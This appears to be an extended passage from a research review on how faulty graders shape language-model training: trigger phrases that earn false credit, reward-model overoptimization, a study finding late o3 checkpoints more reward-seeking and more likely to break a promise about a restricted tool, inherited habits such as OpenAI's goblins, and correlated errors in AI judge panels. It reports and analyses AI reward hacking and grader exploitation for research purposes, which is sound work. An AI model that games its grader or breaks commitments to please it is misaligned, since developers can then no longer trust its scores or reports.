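Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, according to the exact grader, of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive when those responses tend to be better than the others in their group and negative when they tend to be worse.

Suppose the policy attempts one sum four times, and only rollout 3 contains "python":

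| Rollout | Answer | True score | True advantage | Faulty grader's score | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3, with "python" | wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |

The conditional advantage of "python" in this group is −1, and its frequency is one in four. The exact grader would have made rollout 3 less probable, but the faulty grader makes it more probable, by as much as the two correct rollouts. On a harder sum, where the other three rollouts are all wrong, rollout 3 would be the only one rewarded, and its advantage would be +1.73. A policy that starts out right about one time in five produces many such groups, in which only the fake code is rewarded.

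Now suppose the trigger is "Certainly" and it appears only in rollout 1. Its conditional advantage is +1, and all four of the grader's scores are right. An auditor checking this group would find nothing wrong. Training would still make "Certainly" more common, because it appears in a correct rollout. Once the wrong rollouts contain it too, the grader passes every rollout and the policy stops learning.

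To test the idea, the researchers looked for three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses. They then trained about 60 separate models, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing one of those phrases. The paper describes four of the results in detail:

| Phrase the grader accepts | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
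| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The phrases with a positive value led to plateaus. The other two had almost the same negative value, but one was harmless and the other left the model repeating its instructions instead of answering. The main measured difference was that the harmful phrase was about twice as common at the start. When a trigger is rare and the responses containing it are usually wrong, the policy can learn to stop using it before the grader's error has much effect.

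Gupta and Joshi summarise this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, which is −1 × 0.25 = −0.25 in the four-rollout example. The original paper names both factors but never multiplies them, and its examples show why the product alone would mislead. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by", which collapsed, and +0.033 for "to the result", which only reached a plateau. A developer needs to know both factors, especially the sign of the conditional advantage.

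Conditional advantage can also change during training, as Lv and colleagues showed in an experiment designed for a different purpose. They ignored the model's answers and rewarded it for using phrases such as "First I need to", which they had collected from a model trained with accurate scores. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, nearly as high as with a proper grader, and then declined because the model had begun to revisit finished solutions repeatedly until it ran out of space to give an answer. The phrases were probably a sign of careful work only when a response contained just a few of them.

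### Why a low error rate before training is not enough

A grader's false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently produces. Suppose a grader accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase and 2% of the others. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, the false positive rate is about 3%. If training raises that share to 90%, the false positive rate rises to about 90%, even though the grader hasn't changed. With a constant false negative rate of 5%, J (1 minus the two error rates) falls from 0.92 to 0.05.

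An audit before training would correctly report the 3%, but that figure would not cap the damage. The audit could even favor the more harmful of two graders. Egashira and colleagues started with a fault that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value, then restricted it to one side. The new grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it produced a worse policy, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided fault kept pushing the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

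An audit's result may not carry over from one policy to another. When Egashira and colleagues started from a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been trained to follow instructions, the "python" fault had no effect, because that model never wrote the word during training. The same model did worse than the others with the "Certainly" fault. Faults also did less harm when they were less consistent. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was close to normal.

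Real graders have shown similar changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the policy learned that an AI judge would accept stock opening phrases, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 maths runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that became fixed within about 170 steps. The problem developed more slowly in training on medical rubrics with a weak judge. As the policy changed, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share showed no such trend.

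The error rate can also rise without any trigger, because a model's mistakes become more convincing as it improves. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The comparison used separate models rather than one model during training, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

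Not every systematic error grows during training. In one experiment with weak programming tests, false positives raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and they became no more common over 800 steps. In another, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, and policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. Wrong answer keys are also systematic, but the policy's outputs do not affect which problems have them, and their effect tends to be gradual. Gupta and Joshi report average losses of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. The investment firm Bridgewater, in what appears to be an account of the same experiments, reports that training on entirely wrong labels was worse than rewarding correct formatting alone.

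A developer cannot use the training score to tell these cases apart. In a plateau or a collapse, the score approaches its maximum, just as it would if the policy had mastered the task. To distinguish them, somebody has to judge recent outputs by the intended standard, using a method that does not share the grader's fault.

Repairing the training takes many more accurate judgements than detecting the fault. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty grader with the exact one on some steps. Using the exact grader on one step in ten was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. At 256 rollouts per step, one step in ten comes to 12,800 accurate judgements over the run, and every second step to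 64,000. An exact program can easily supply that many, but people could not for most real tasks, so human checks are better suited to finding a fault that the developer can then fix in the grader.

### Reward-model overoptimization

Developers had seen the same pattern with reward models before they turned to verifiers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how a policy can keep gaining score from a learned reward model while its true quality falls. Once every response in a group passes a yes-or-no grader, all the scores are equal and the policy stops changing. A reward model's scores have no such ceiling, so a slightly higher score is usually possible and the policy can keep drifting.

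Later work found signs of overoptimization with AI judges that return a verdict on each of several criteria. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems, using a judge that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test instead of running the tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's real test score peaked at 0.704 early in the run and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a judge of about 30 billion parameters, the real test score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. Training with the actual tests gave a peak of 0.900.

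Both judges accepted more than 90% of the passing outputs from their own policies, so an audit that looked only for false negatives would have approved either one. The smaller judge's weakness was accepting failing outputs. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges' scores and the real scores come from different sets of problems, so the researchers describe the smaller judge's result only as consistent with overoptimization.

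Other reports describe larger losses. In one cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers scored whole answers with a reward model built to grade the individual steps of a solution. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

### How far small experiments speak for frontier training

The study by Egashira and colleagues gives the clearest account of cause and effect in this literature, but it used only one arithmetic task and handwritten faults. Real graders have several faults at once, and some depend on the question as well as the response. When the researchers combined two faults, the results varied by model. In one combination, the rule against English led Qwen to write in Chinese, which also kept it from writing "Certainly", so it was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely under the same pair.

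The main pattern appeared with three random seeds and three training algorithms, and again in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It held only in part for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, where the "python" fault had no effect and accepting near misses mostly led to a collapse instead of a plateau. The advantage formula has no term for model size, so if a wrong answer passes the grader while others in its group fail, training will reinforce it at any scale. But small experiments cannot show how often a large model would find a real grader's faults, or how soon its developers would notice.

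The wider literature does not fill that gap. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of grader errors on long tasks in which a model uses tools, although developers now train heavily on such tasks.

One piece of evidence from a frontier developer is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which examined saved versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite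 style. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. If a model writes code to please the grader, its two copies should write in different styles.

The difference between the copies grew over the course of the run. It stayed small and fairly flat when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model had learned about the grader from the documents strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early version.

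This experiment did not measure any grader's error rate, and it covers one training run at one company. But it weakens the most reassuring of the arithmetic results, that a grader fault does no harm if the policy never produces the output that triggers it. That held for small models that found triggers by chance. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards might produce a trigger that appeared in none of its earlier outputs, so an audit of those outputs would have missed it.

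## How errors pass from one model generation to the next

Developers usually use an existing model to build a new one, whether to write training examples, to grade the new model's work, or as the starting point for further training. If training has led a model to often exploit a false positive in its grader, each of these uses can pass that behavior on to the next model, even after somebody has repaired the grader. The first audit matters much more than later ones if the behavior grows with each new model, whereas if it fades, people have several chances to catch it with little harm done.

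### Copied outputs, inherited graders and continued training

Suppose a grader gave too much credit to responses that open by praising the user's question, and model A learned to open that way. The developer now wants to build model B.

The developer may train B to imitate A's responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. B then learns the praise too, even though no grader is involved. The same can happen by accident if A's text reaches the web and B's developer collects it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) cites an estimate that AI now generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Because many developers collect text from the same sites, one company's grading error can end up in another company's model.

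The developer may instead use A as a grader. If A has learned to open with praise, it may also prefer responses that do so, and B would then learn the habit from A's scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models can share AI judges' preference for text from similar models, so a policy built from the same model as its grader may get inflated scores regardless of the quality of its output. Earlier models also grade the text that later models train on. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web documents. Its makers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate documents for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used the classifier to decide which documents to keep.

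The developer may instead keep A's parameters and train them further on new preferences from users or AI judges. The habit is then present from the first step, and every new round can strengthen it.

### A simple recursion

The following formula is only an illustration, but it shows why the strength of inheritance matters so much:

next bias = g × present bias + new error

The bias could be the number of percentage points by which a model overuses some phrase. The factor g is how much of that bias is passed on to the next generation, as a multiple of the original, and the new error is whatever that generation's own grader adds. If g is below 1, the new model inherits only part of the bias, for instance because it also learns from clean data or corrects some of its teacher's mistakes. If g is above 1, each model exaggerates the bias it inherits.

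In the table, the first generation has a bias of 1 point. In the upper rows, the grader adds another point in each later generation. In the lower rows, somebody repairs the grader after the first generation, so it adds no more bias.

| | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader never repaired, g = 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| Grader never repaired, g = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
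| Grader never repaired, g = 1.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 8.13 | 13.19 |
| Repaired after generation 1, g = 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Repaired after generation 1, g = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired after generation 1, g = 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 |

With g = 0.5, old errors fade, and the total never exceeds 2 points even if the grader is not repaired. With g = 1, old errors persist and each generation adds its own, so repairing the grader stops the increase but leaves the existing bias in place. With g = 1.5, the bias keeps growing after the repair.

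Human checks can therefore lower the new error by finding the grader's fault, and lower g by finding the inherited habit in the outputs or training data. In this model, if g is 1.5, removing more than a third of the inherited bias in each generation brings it below 1 and stops the runaway growth. Removing 40%, for example, lowers g to 0.9.

The formula simplifies real training, where g can differ between habits and between routes, and no habit can appear in more than 100% of responses. A linear formula is still a reasonable place to start. Vu and colleagues analysed a more detailed linear system, in which several developers' models train on one another's outputs, and report that it can reproduce the range of behaviour they saw in experiments with language models. However, their system tracks errors in a model's parameters, so the result doesn't directly cover habits learned from a grader.

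### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case from a commercial developer is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase looked especially alarming at the time.

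A few months later, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. This time the company found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference but not why the playfulness so often involved goblins.

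OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If those words had not affected the reward, the share would have been roughly half. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were in any dataset.

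The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common under those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. If mentions tripled in Nerdy responses, for example, they would also have roughly tripled elsewhere, from a much lower level. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the personality training to the model's general behaviour.

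The habit also got into the training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain a tic, the tic becomes more common in rollouts, and those rollouts are then used for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also mentioned too often, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

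In March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign of the habit, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to limit the habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of these and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

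OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from fine-tuning data and how much from the reward itself. In the recursion, GPT-5.5's goblins could therefore reflect a high g, a large new error, or some of each. To separate the two causes, the company would have had to train otherwise identical copies with and without the contaminated data.

Complaints, one researcher's curiosity and employees' reports prompted the investigations, while no benchmark score fell and no training metric spiked. A human audit of individual scores might well have missed the fault, because a single goblin in a playful answer is acceptable, and an auditor who applied the intended standard would have agreed with a high score. The fault became visible only when someone counted particular words across many responses or compared the scores of responses with and without those words.

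### Experiments that separate the routes

Controlled experiments can separate the factors that are mixed together in the goblin case, but most leave out the grader. The main exception is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which repeatedly trained a policy against a learned grader that made mistakes. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their predecessors' text or on a fixed preference for it. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on their own answers to increasingly hard problems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined a single transfer from one model to another.

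| Experiment | What reaches the next model | Rounds | Faulty grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Text by the previous model | Up to 20 | No, only recycled text |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | The previous model's parameters and a preference for its text | 4 or more | A built-in preference stands in for one |
| Wolf and colleagues | A retrained grader and, in some versions, the policy's parameters | 4 | Yes |
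| Lee and colleagues | The previous model's answers | Up to about 100 | No, except in one test with mazes |
| Nief and colleagues | Number sequences by a biased model | 1 | No |

### Repeated imitation and repeated preference training

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound across generations, making each new model more deeply biased than the last. It cites evidence that models tend to exaggerate biases in their training data, and that people in hiring experiments who worked with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. These findings make compounding plausible, but each covers only one step, from data to model or from model to person. The evidence doesn't include measurements of a bias from one model to the next.

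Roe and colleagues followed traits through successive generations of models. "Idempotent" in their title is a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, a mystical tone they called "bliss", and "lucky", a superstitious optimism. In the imitation experiments, they first trained a model on a small set of examples of the trait. That model answered open-ended questions about work, health and other personal matters, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. The fresh copy then wrote the answers used to train the next one, and so on, with only the text passing from model to model.

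An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100, using 12 questions per trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

Traits mostly persisted or faded. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Amplification occurred with very small datasets, but small changes could prevent it. In one set-up, the lucky trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and faded almost to zero when it had trained on 26. When the researchers repeated set-ups that had produced amplification, keeping the same first model and changing only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the first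 model, it grew in 1 of 170.

They also had models write standalone documents, to imitate the way AI text gets into web data. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs (4.4%). Models in which a trait grew usually became less coherent. One scored close to the maximum for luckiness while writing little except emojis, which any human reader would have noticed.

Roe and colleagues find this reassuring because it implies that imitation at worst passes a trait on at its existing strength. But that worst case is g = 1, and when g = 1, a grader that adds a small error in every generation produces a bias that keeps growing. Their experiments introduced the trait only once, at the start, so they correspond to the lower rows of the recursion table. Commercial developers use graders in every generation, which puts them closer to the upper rows.

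Preference training gave a different result. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less probable, without a separate reward model. In each cycle, they trained the latest model further on pairs whose chosen responses came from that model and whose rejected responses came from the original model. The lucky and bliss traits grew in most set-ups, in some cases to an extreme level. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice, grew only slightly. The AI judge generally still rated the text as coherent, though in one example the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth cycle.

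The amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. It also did not appear when the researchers kept training a single model on its own documents without preference pairs. It seems to depend on combining preference pairs with continued training. Imitation gives the model a fixed target to copy, while a preference for the newest output pushes it further from the original model each cycle, and continued training adds those pushes together.

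The experiments always treated the latest model's output as the preferred one, so they show what a grader with a constant bias towards the newest model could do, rather than one that makes ordinary mistakes. Real users or judges might prefer a little more optimism but object to a lot more. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work that found more amplification than they did, including an experiment in which GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model, became more politically biased when it trained repeatedly on its own political documents.

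### Repairing the grader between rounds

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes closest to what happens when a developer keeps auditing and retraining a grader. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main graders were reward models with 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human raters, and the researchers treated its judgements as the truth. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new grader on these choices and trained the policy against that grader.

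In the first round, the policy exploited the grader so heavily that the policy's true score turned negative. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at the same distance from the policy's starting point, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The best results came from training the new grader on all the labels collected so far, not just the latest 1,000. The gains shrank after the third round, and none of the methods tried eliminated overoptimization.

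Repairing the grader helped much less when policies carried their parameters forward. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy exploited the grader again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, although the new graders had fresh, accurate labels. The researchers think prolonged training had made the policy's responses so similar that there was little left to select from. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better, but runs that had gone badly wrong still did not recover.

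For audits, this means that it matters when a fault is found, not only whether it is found. A developer who can return to a model from before the fault needs only a better grader, but one who has no clean model, or can't afford to redo the training since then, may be left with a damaged policy. The simulated human in this experiment was always right by definition, and the models were tiny, so its numbers are not a forecast for a large commercial model.

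### Error avalanches

Roe and colleagues kept question difficulty roughly constant. When Lee and colleagues raised it in every round, recycled errors became far more destructive.

The main models had 14 million parameters and learned tasks such as addition from correct examples. For ordinary addition, a model first trained on 2 million problems with numbers of up to 10 digits. It then answered 50,000 problems with 11-digit numbers, and its answers were added to the training data as if they were correct, without anyone checking them. The improved model then answered 12-digit problems, and so on. Performance collapsed within ten rounds.

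The researchers call this an error avalanche. A model that trains on wrong 11-digit answers becomes worse at 12-digit problems, so its next labels contain more errors, and the model that trains on those labels is worse still. Models also memorised their mistakes. When the researchers retested them on problems they had once answered wrongly, accuracy fell as the rounds continued.

The same kind of model avoided an error avalanche when it wrote numbers backwards, which let it add from the last digit and carry as it went. It progressed from 16 digits to about 100 with almost no errors and no filtering. To test how much error the process could tolerate, the researchers added artificial mistakes to the data for this easier task in either round 5 or round 20, then continued training for five more rounds. Accuracy held until the added errors passed a threshold, then crashed. The threshold was higher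 in round 20, when the model had trained for longer. Mistakes that resembled the model's own, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random numbers of the right length.

Simple filters prevented most of the damage on harder tasks. Wrong sums were often too short because the model dropped digits. Discarding unusually short answers allowed ordinary addition to reach 70 digits with over 98% accuracy. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models separately and kept an answer only when at least four agreed. This raised the share of correct labels from 31% to 93.3% on problems that multiplied a 5-digit number by a 6-digit one. Neither filter used an answer key or a person. They worked because the errors had a visible feature or differed between models, but a habit learned from a shared grader may have no visible feature and may be the same in every model.

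One test used a filter that resembles a faulty grader. The models had to find the shortest path through a maze, and a program filtered their answers before the next model trained on them. Filtering helped much less when the program checked only that a path ended in the right place than when it checked that every move was legal. A path that jumps through a wall to the exit passes the weaker check, and the next model learns from it.

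An avalanche of errors occurs only when a model labels problems harder than those it has mastered and nothing reliable corrects it. Developers create similar conditions whenever they use a model's own solutions to train it on harder work. Lee and colleagues tested only tasks with exact answers and a clear scale of difficulty, so their results don't show where the threshold for an avalanche would be in programming or research.

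### Subliminal learning

A filter for creature words works only if a habit leaves visible traces in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a habit may pass between models without such traces, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the design, as Nief and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction, and sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. A human auditor who read every training example would find nothing about cats.

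The proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes the probabilities it assigns to digits. Training adjusts the student's parameters to match those digits, and in some cases the same adjustment also increases the student's preference for cats. Nief and colleagues cite another study in which the effect disappeared when researchers excluded the digits on which teacher and student disagreed from the training.

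Nief and colleagues found the effect to be real but fragile. They used 10,000 number lists per experiment and trained mostly by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose as high as 50.4% when training and testing used the same standard opening instruction. With no opening instruction in the test, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. The effect was also weak or absent with too few or too many added parameters, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

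Their title calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, which may go too far. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's public service, and OpenAI does not disclose the training method that service uses. These experiments also all cover a single step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a hidden trait would survive several generations. For now, subliminal learning is a reason to test a new model's behaviour directly as well as reading its training data, but it is weak evidence that grader errors commonly spread this way.

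### Model collapse and the value of old data

The best-known warning about recycled data is model collapse, the deterioration that Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 in models trained repeatedly on generated text. Vu and colleagues explain that generated text contains too little of the rare material in the original data, so each generation learns from a narrower sample. If one document in a thousand covers a rare disease, a sample of 500 documents has a 61% chance of containing none that do. A model trained only on a sample with none cannot learn about the disease or teach its successor about it.

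In the original model collapse scenario, each model's output replaced the next model's whole training set, which Vu and colleagues consider unrealistic. The public records of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families suggest that developers add new data to the old. Later studies found that keeping the original data prevents collapse and puts an upper limit on the error.

If every generation adds a batch of the same size and the developer discards old batches, each batch's random error adds in full to what came before, so after five generations the expected squared error is five times that of the first. If the developer keeps every batch, the fifth is only a fifth of the data, so it shifts the result by a fifth of its own error and adds only 1/25 of the first generation's expected squared error. The total after five generations is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25, or about 1.46 times that of the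 first, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times, however many generations follow.

That limit depends on the errors being random. If one faulty grader selected every batch, the errors would all be in the same direction, and the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. This is less than half of the 5 that would build up without the old data, but the sum keeps growing slowly without limit. Old data also helps only if it is free of the fault. OpenAI's fine-tuning data already contained goblins, so keeping that data unfiltered would have preserved them.

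## Why a second AI grader does not replace human checks

A developer who worries about one grader's errors can ask another AI model to check its scores. The second model is cheap enough to read every rollout, and it will find real mistakes, because two models rarely fail on exactly the same items. But it cannot tell the developer how many mistakes remain. The argument has four steps:

1. Agreement between two graders shows that they are consistent with each other, not that they are correct.
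2. Graders with similar training tend to make the same errors.
3. A vote removes an error only if most of the graders do not share it.
4. To learn how often the graders are wrong together, a developer needs some judgement that does not share their errors. It can come from a person or from another source outside the system.

### Three judges, each wrong on 10% of items

Suppose three AI judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and each is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two judges err on the same item, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If they always err on the same items, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so adding the second and third judges does not reduce the error rate.

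| | Independent errors | Errors always on the same items | No errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges agree | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 10% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 10% | 0% |

The last two columns show the same agreement, so comparing the judges with one another cannot distinguish a perfect panel from one that is wrong on 10% of items. Voting helps only the panel whose members agree less.

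If two judges have the same error rate e and err independently, their error rate can be estimated from how often they agree. They agree on (1 − e)² + e² of items, so 82% agreement implies e = 10%. Statisticians use more elaborate versions of this method to estimate error rates without an answer key. But judges that always err together also always agree, so the method gives them an error rate of zero. A developer needs outside labels to find out whether the errors are independent.

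Disagreement between two graders is more informative than agreement, because when two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one must be wrong. If the graders disagree on 18% of items, their error rates add up to at least 18%. Comparing them therefore gives a lower limit on the number of errors, but not an upper limit.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers express the overlap between judges as a number of effective votes:

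effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as n votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine leading models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

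The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and that of independent voting, even when the methods used the correct answers.

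Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagree about many of the pairs. Kohli allowed for this by estimating each judge's accuracy separately on pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, but this adjustment explained only 6.8% of the gap. Human annotators were not fully independent either, and Kohli puts them at 5.79 effective votes on the same data.

Adding more judges does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three tasks of this type and found that they amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60/30/10 split between three labels, as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones made the panel more diverse and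 slightly more accurate, but Li and colleagues needed the human labels to know which judges to replace.

### Better judges, more similar mistakes

Better models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, according to Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their own results with newer models point the same way. Their judges picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of graders.

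| Panel | Effective votes | Average judge correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three judges in the second row come from different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models to the six frontier judges more than doubled the panel's effective votes, because the two groups share few errors. But the mixed panel was less accurate than the three best judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes measure how much independent information a panel contains and do not predict how accurate its majority will be.

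On 300 pairs about safety, the same three judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote did worse, at 68.0%. This time the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. A developer would need reference labels for the specific task to know which panel to use.

At a correlation of 0.56, a second judge would miss most of the first judge's errors in an audit. Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 80 of 1,000 items. They would both be wrong on about 48 items, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent. They would disagree on about 64 items, and each would be wrong on half of those. A person who read only the disagreements would find 32 of the first judge's 80 errors and conclude that its error rate was 3.2%, when the true rate is 8%.

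Training can increase the overlap between graders' errors, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained policies against AI judges and used another AI judge as the gold standard. Policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write responses that also fooled the gold-standard judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Two judges that share few errors on ordinary text may share many more on text that a policy has optimised to score well with one of them.

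A panel can be a better grader than a single model. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels of small, varied models outperformed one large judge on six datasets. If a panel costs little, a developer may well want to train with it, but agreement among its models is not a substitute for measuring the panel's errors.

### Models that grade themselves

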